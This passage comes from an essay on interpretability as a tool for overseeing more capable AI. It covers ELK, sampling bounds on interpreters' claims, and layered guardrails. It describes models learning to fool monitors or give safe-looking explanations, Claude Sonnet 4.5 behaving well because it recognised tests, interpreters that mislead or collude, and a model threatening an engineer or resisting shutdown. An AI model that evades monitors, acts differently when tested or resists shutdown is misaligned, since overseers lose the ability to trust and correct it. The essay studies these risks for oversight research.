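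Many foreign concepts are still combinations of familiar ones. Suppose a weak vision model has a unit that activates for both wolves and huskies in snow. An interpreter might label the unit "wolf" and make wrong predictions about huskies. By testing more pictures, it could find the description "wolf, or husky in snow", which requires no new concept. Philosophers would still ask whether the unit represents wolves but sometimes activates by mistake, or correctly represents this odd mixture. They call this the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't solve it.

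Other concepts may be harder to build from familiar parts. If Deutsch is right that people are universal explainers, a superintelligence could presumably learn any concept a person has, though McGinn's idea of cognitive closure allows for exceptions. Either way, the superintelligence would need suitable evidence. In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to match the representations of separately trained models without any examples of which items correspond. They succeeded with everyday photographs and their captions but failed on four other data sets, including environmental sounds and medical scans. They found that matching two models with little in common requires paired examples.

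An interpreter with a copy of a neural network can produce as many such examples as it likes by giving the network inputs that the interpreter already understands and recording the activations. An interpreter with only a brain scan would first have to turn the scan into a working simulation, or find recordings of other people's brain activity made while they looked, listened or spoke.

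## What follows for oversight

Overseers have to decide whether to release an AI system, restrict it or switch it off. If the system is more capable than they are, they can try to read its internal data with their own tools, or they can have another AI read it and report to them, but the two approaches fail in different ways.

### People reading a more capable system

In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* (If Anyone Builds It), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that researchers are still bad at reading an AI's thoughts, and that a superintelligence's thoughts will be harder to read than those of today's models. They are answering a claim they often hear, including from a few heads of AI laboratories, that an AI can't deceive people who have full access to its "brain" because it would have to think at least once that deception would be useful, and someone would notice.

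Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that other AIs could interpret an AI's internal data for us. They argue that weak ones will probably fail where brilliant scientists have failed, and that one smart enough to succeed would probably be dangerous itself. Some recent results are evidence against this. NLAs detected suspicions that Claude never voiced, and specially trained small explainers often described features better than much larger general-purpose models did. An interpreter may therefore be useful for reading internal data without being very capable in general, though nobody has tried this on a subject far more capable than people.

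They also object that a working alarm would not tell anyone how to fix the AI. Developers might just train the AI until the alarm stopped, and Yudkowsky and Soares think it is much easier to teach an AI to fool a monitor than to change what it wants. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that models may learn to give safe-looking explanations that don't trigger safety filters.

Developers can use an alarm to look for the cause of a problem, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced Claude's replies in Russian to faulty training data. A model gets no direct reward for evading an alarm that plays no part in its training. But if developers keep changing the data and release the first version that doesn't set off the alarm, they may still end up with a model that evades it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that reading an AI's thoughts would help but not solve the problem, and that humanity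 should back off from building superintelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was much more hopeful in spring 2025. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he bet that within five to ten years researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably reveal problems such as tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, as doctors do with patients. If the treatment is to train the model until the scan looks clean, this is the procedure Yudkowsky and Soares warn about.

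Amodei based his argument mainly on the field's recent pace. Researchers had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized version of Claude, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In one exercise, a team planted a problem in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. He worried that AI was advancing even faster, and that systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he recommended more research, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and limits on chip exports to China. He thought the export limits could give democracies a lead of a year or two, part of which they could use to work on interpretability.

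Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Its NLAs are progress towards this, since they helped an AI agent trace a planted problem to its cause. But most of the claims about details in their output were false, so they don't yet detect problems reliably.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think a full mechanistic explanation is the wrong goal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, but people want an explanation short enough to hold in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a far simpler model could probably do the same job. A short explanation would also leave out rare cases, which are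 often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think the field has achieved little in more than a decade. For example, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the format of the task changed slightly, those neurons accounted for less of the model's performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study and adjust patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

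Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about size is convincing for whole models but not for single behaviours. Claude is enormous, yet one sentence about untranslated training data explains why it answered in Russian. A superintelligence might be able to use a terabytes-long explanation, but people would then have to trust its summary. The claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh after the results of 2026. However, NLAs describe whole activations, which is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to neuron-by-neuron analysis.

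Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, shares some of their doubts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) does not expect current research to produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence, which also include fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming and setting traps that tempt it to reveal its intentions. He told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", the simple classifiers that work directly on activations.

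*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by his team at Google DeepMind in December 2025, explains why the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had predicted that a classifier built from their features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly wrong. The team was more impressed by Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in tests had fallen to zero, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent, which made the test informative again even though they understood very little of the model.

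The DeepMind team now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are problems in today's models that resemble those it expects in future ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises measuring progress this way. The team acknowledges that proxy tasks can mislead. For example, a lie detector that responds only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could do very well on a proxy task but miss a model that deceives people strategically. This matters most for superintelligence, because no superintelligent system exists to test the methods on.

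So far, the NLA results fit Nanda's position best, since they are useful but often wrong. They don't settle his dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, who would agree that partial tools help but would still consider it reckless to build a superintelligence with nothing better.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Suppose a more capable AI does the interpreting. It may know exactly what the subject is doing, but people still need it to tell them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analysed a general form of this problem for ARC, the research group behind AlgZoo. They imagine a vault that uses AI to protect a diamond:

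1. A predictor receives video from a camera and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.
2. People rate the predicted videos. The system searches for actions that lead to videos people would rate highly.
3. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and make the camera show a picture of it. The predicted video looks fine, so the system may choose this plan.
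4. The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its internals, or it could not have predicted the video. The developers therefore add a reporter, which uses those internals to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.
5. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

Training might produce what Christiano and colleagues call a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents. The predictor might keep track of what is at each point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A direct translator would then locate the diamond and give the human description that fits.

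Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?"

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
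| A thief takes it and fakes the video | The diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like those in the first two rows, because people would give the wrong answer in the last one. Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so their scores give no reason to prefer the direct translator. Labeling mistakes favor the human simulator. If people mislabel three of 1,000 cases, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect direct translator matches only 997.

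More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool all of them, and people would be adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case, and tested each proposal by trying to construct a situation where it fails.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later offered prizes for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes proposals to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator gives different answers in two situations that look identical on camera. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that randomises its answers, which would do well by this measure without being honest.

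In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that such training may produce an AI that gives whatever answer the evaluator would accept, even if the evaluator never made a mistake during training. This can happen if the training method treats all AIs that perform perfectly in training as equally good, and the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. The paper calls answers truthful if they are correct and honest if they give the AI's best guess. Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable and well-informed AI is honest exactly when it is truthful, but rewarding correct answers in training may still fail to produce an honest AI.

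For example, an AI might learn to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels. Even if the labels are all right, the AI could have learned to predict what the engineer would say. It would then approve code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. If the engineer also makes mistakes during training, and those mistakes follow a learnable pattern, the theorem has a stronger conclusion: every AI that maximises its reward in all situations will imitate the engineer.

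The result for perfect labels shows that dishonesty is possible but not that it is likely. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and nobody knows whether they favour honest ones. The proof doesn't cover feedback based on a model's internals, which Friedl and colleagues leave for later work. But its assumption that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables is too optimistic. If the AI has concepts that people lack, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

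Some experimental results are more encouraging. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that simple probes could recover the right answers from the activations of "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in certain circumstances. The paper also proposes training a second persona inside a model to report what the model knows, arguing that this persona can use the model's internal states directly. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, then asking it for the answers an ideal evaluator would reward. Nobody can supply an ideal evaluator's labels for the hardest questions, so this method again depends on how the model generalizes from its training.

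An interpreter that explains another AI to people could fail in the same way as the vault's reporter, by reporting what an auditor with the transcript would expect the subject's activations to represent rather than what they do represent. NLAs may already have an early version of this problem if they draw their own conclusions from traces of the text.

### What checking a sample can establish

Suppose an interpreter produces a report with 10,000 claims about a model, and people are able to check 9,000 of them. They pick 59 of those at random and find no errors. If 5 per cent or more of the 9,000 were false, the probability of such a clean result would be at most:

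0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

They can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of the checkable claims are false. If they checked 299 claims without finding an error, they could say with the same confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are false.

This still allows up to about 450 false claims among the 9,000, and one of them might be the claim that matters most. None of the other 1,000 claims could have been in the sample, so it provides no statistical bound for them, and all 1,000 could be false. To extend the result to them, people would have to assume that the interpreter is as accurate where they can't check it as where they can. A human simulator violates that assumption because it gives the answers people would give, including their mistakes.

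### Other checks on an interpreter's report

People can test some claims indirectly when they can't look up the answer. If the interpreter says that a model behaves well only because it has noticed a test, it should be able to say which details of the prompt revealed the test. Overseers can then remove those details and see whether the behaviour changes. Nanda's team recommends this kind of prediction as a test of understanding, and used it to investigate why models resisted being shut down. A correct prediction shows that the explanation works for the cases people tried, but not that it describes the real mechanism, since someone can predict a sorting program's output without knowing its method. People must also be able to recognise the predicted behaviour, which could be difficult if the claim is about subtle sabotage.

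Interventions on the subject's activations provide more direct evidence of causes. If a single direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, removing it should stop the refusals, and experiments have confirmed this. But the results can be hard to interpret. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensate, so a part that seems unimportant may not be. A change in behaviour may also be a side effect. In the Sonnet 4.5 experiment, researchers had to consider whether the model behaved worse because it no longer treated the situation as a possible test or because they had disturbed something else.

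Researchers can measure an interpreter's success rate by giving it models with planted problems. For example, they can train a hidden goal into a model and ask the interpreter to find it without being told what it is. An interpreter that finds 45 out of 50 planted goals is clearly good at finding goals of that kind. But planted goals must be simple enough for people to specify, and a goal that developed during ordinary training may take a different form. A very capable interpreter might also recognise the test and report honestly only while being tested.

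Several interpreters can examine the same model separately. Suppose there are three, and each gets 10 per cent of its claims wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will get the same claim wrong only once in 1,000 claims. If a shared blind spot causes half of each one's errors, all three will be wrong about at least 50 claims in 1,000. Interpreters that began as copies of one model, or learned from the same descriptions, are likely to share blind spots. They could also coordinate to mislead people. Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement, because it proves that at least one interpreter is wrong. Barez and colleagues suggest a version of this check for a model that explains itself, in which people ask it the same question in different words and look for contradictions.

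Reconstruction, the test used to train NLAs, is the weakest check on whether a report is true, because an NLA can pass it with descriptions that are almost entirely false.

People can use all of these checks without repeating the interpreter's work, so the checks might still be useful when the interpreter is far more capable than people are. Interventions and planted problems seem most useful against an interpreter that tells people what they expect to hear, because these tests can show that their expectations are wrong.

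### Guardrails for automated interpretability

Barez and colleagues combine several of these checks in a proposal for overseeing automated interpretability, in which AI systems do most of the analysis. Their framework has five layers:

- Human sampling: experts review a random share of the explanations, such as 5 per cent, without knowing which ones automated checks have already flagged or approved.
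- Consistency and causality: the system explains the same thing several times, with different settings or different explainer models, and inconsistent answers trigger a review. Auditors or automated tools also test some explanations by intervening on the subject.
- Adversarial tests: auditors build features or mechanisms designed to fool the system and see whether they succeed.
- Error rates: the system states its confidence and is tested on cases with known explanations. Its reports must include an estimated error rate.
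- Regulation: regulators treat an automated explanation as a hypothesis until it has passed human or causal checks. They require reproducible results and repeat the analysis when the subject or the system changes.

In the example of the 10,000 claims, a 5 per cent sample of the checkable ones would be 450. If all 450 were correct, people could put the error rate among the checkable claims below about 0.7 per cent, but they would learn nothing about the remaining 1,000. The adversarial tests and interventions may check some of those. The framework includes no method for handling claims that no available test can check.

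Some of the risks the framework addresses would exist even if every AI involved were honest. An explainer with a systematic error repeats it for every feature it describes. People may trust a report too much because it looks thorough. And if developers use automated explanations to improve the models that write the next explanations, errors can reinforce themselves while the scores go up.

Barez and colleagues also rate six approaches to interpretability on how well they scale to large models and how robust they are to deception by the model. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements.

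| Approach | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Improve safety now with partial understanding | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Explain the whole network | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how abilities form in training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict and shape behaviour through training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Have models explain themselves | High | Low |
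| Automated | Have AI systems do the analysis | Medium | Low |

People who rely on an AI's report would be using the introspective or automated approach, the two rated lowest for robustness. The ambitious approach is rated highly for what it would offer if it succeeded. Barez and colleagues note that its results so far come mainly from small, controlled experiments, and it is unclear whether its methods will work on the most advanced models.

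### Which guarantees need full understanding

How much understanding overseers need depends on what they want to know. To show that a model has a dangerous tendency, they need only one confirmed example. An unreliable tool can find it, because they can check the finding by other means before they act on it. Even a weak alarm may be enough if the model gives it many chances. Suppose an alarm detects 30 per cent of deceptive thoughts, and its chance of detecting one doesn't depend on whether it missed the others. The probability that it detects at least one of ten is:

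1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

If an alarm can't detect a certain type of deceptive thought, it will miss ten such thoughts as surely as one. A model that has learned to evade the alarm will mostly have thoughts of that type.

To explain a single incident, overseers need to know which parts of the model or its training caused the behaviour, and they can ignore the rest. They have the transcript, and can rerun the model with one detail changed. If a model facing shutdown has threatened an engineer, they might want to know whether it was trying to preserve itself or had misunderstood its instructions. They could remove the threat of shutdown, clarify the instructions, or suppress a representation they suspect caused the behaviour, and compare the results. Even a correct causal explanation of this one behaviour may not reveal what else the model would do.

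Ruling out all bad behaviour is much harder. Barez and colleagues warn that a model's own report can't establish that it has no hidden goals or deceptive reasoning. A search by an outside interpreter can't establish this either if it covers only part of the model, because the problem might be in the rest. To rule out bad behaviour by examining the model's internals, overseers need an explanation that accounts for everything that could produce it. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about rare cases applies here, since any summary short enough for a person to follow might omit the one case that matters.

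Overseers can sometimes get a narrower guarantee without understanding the model. A computer with no connection to the outside world can't send an email, whatever the model running on it outputs. *The limited upside of interpretability* recommends simple safety plans of this kind, such as limiting the actions an AI can take. In the discussion below the essay, its author compares such measures to the laboratories where scientists study the most dangerous viruses. These measures rule out only the actions they block, so a model that can't send an email may still persuade someone who reads its answers to send one.

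If people can't rule out a catastrophe, they might accept proof that it is extremely unlikely. ARC's mechanistic estimates are meant to provide such proof, but its researchers have not yet fully explained even their 432-weight network.

People would need to trust a superintelligence less if they asked it for a mathematical proof that a model has some property and checked the proof with simple software, as mathematicians did for the five-state Busy Beaver machines. A checked proof would hold regardless of how the superintelligence found it or whether it was honest. But people would first have to define the property precisely, and nobody knows how to express "never deceives its overseers" as a statement about a network's weights. A proof of the wrong statement could pass every check and give people false confidence.
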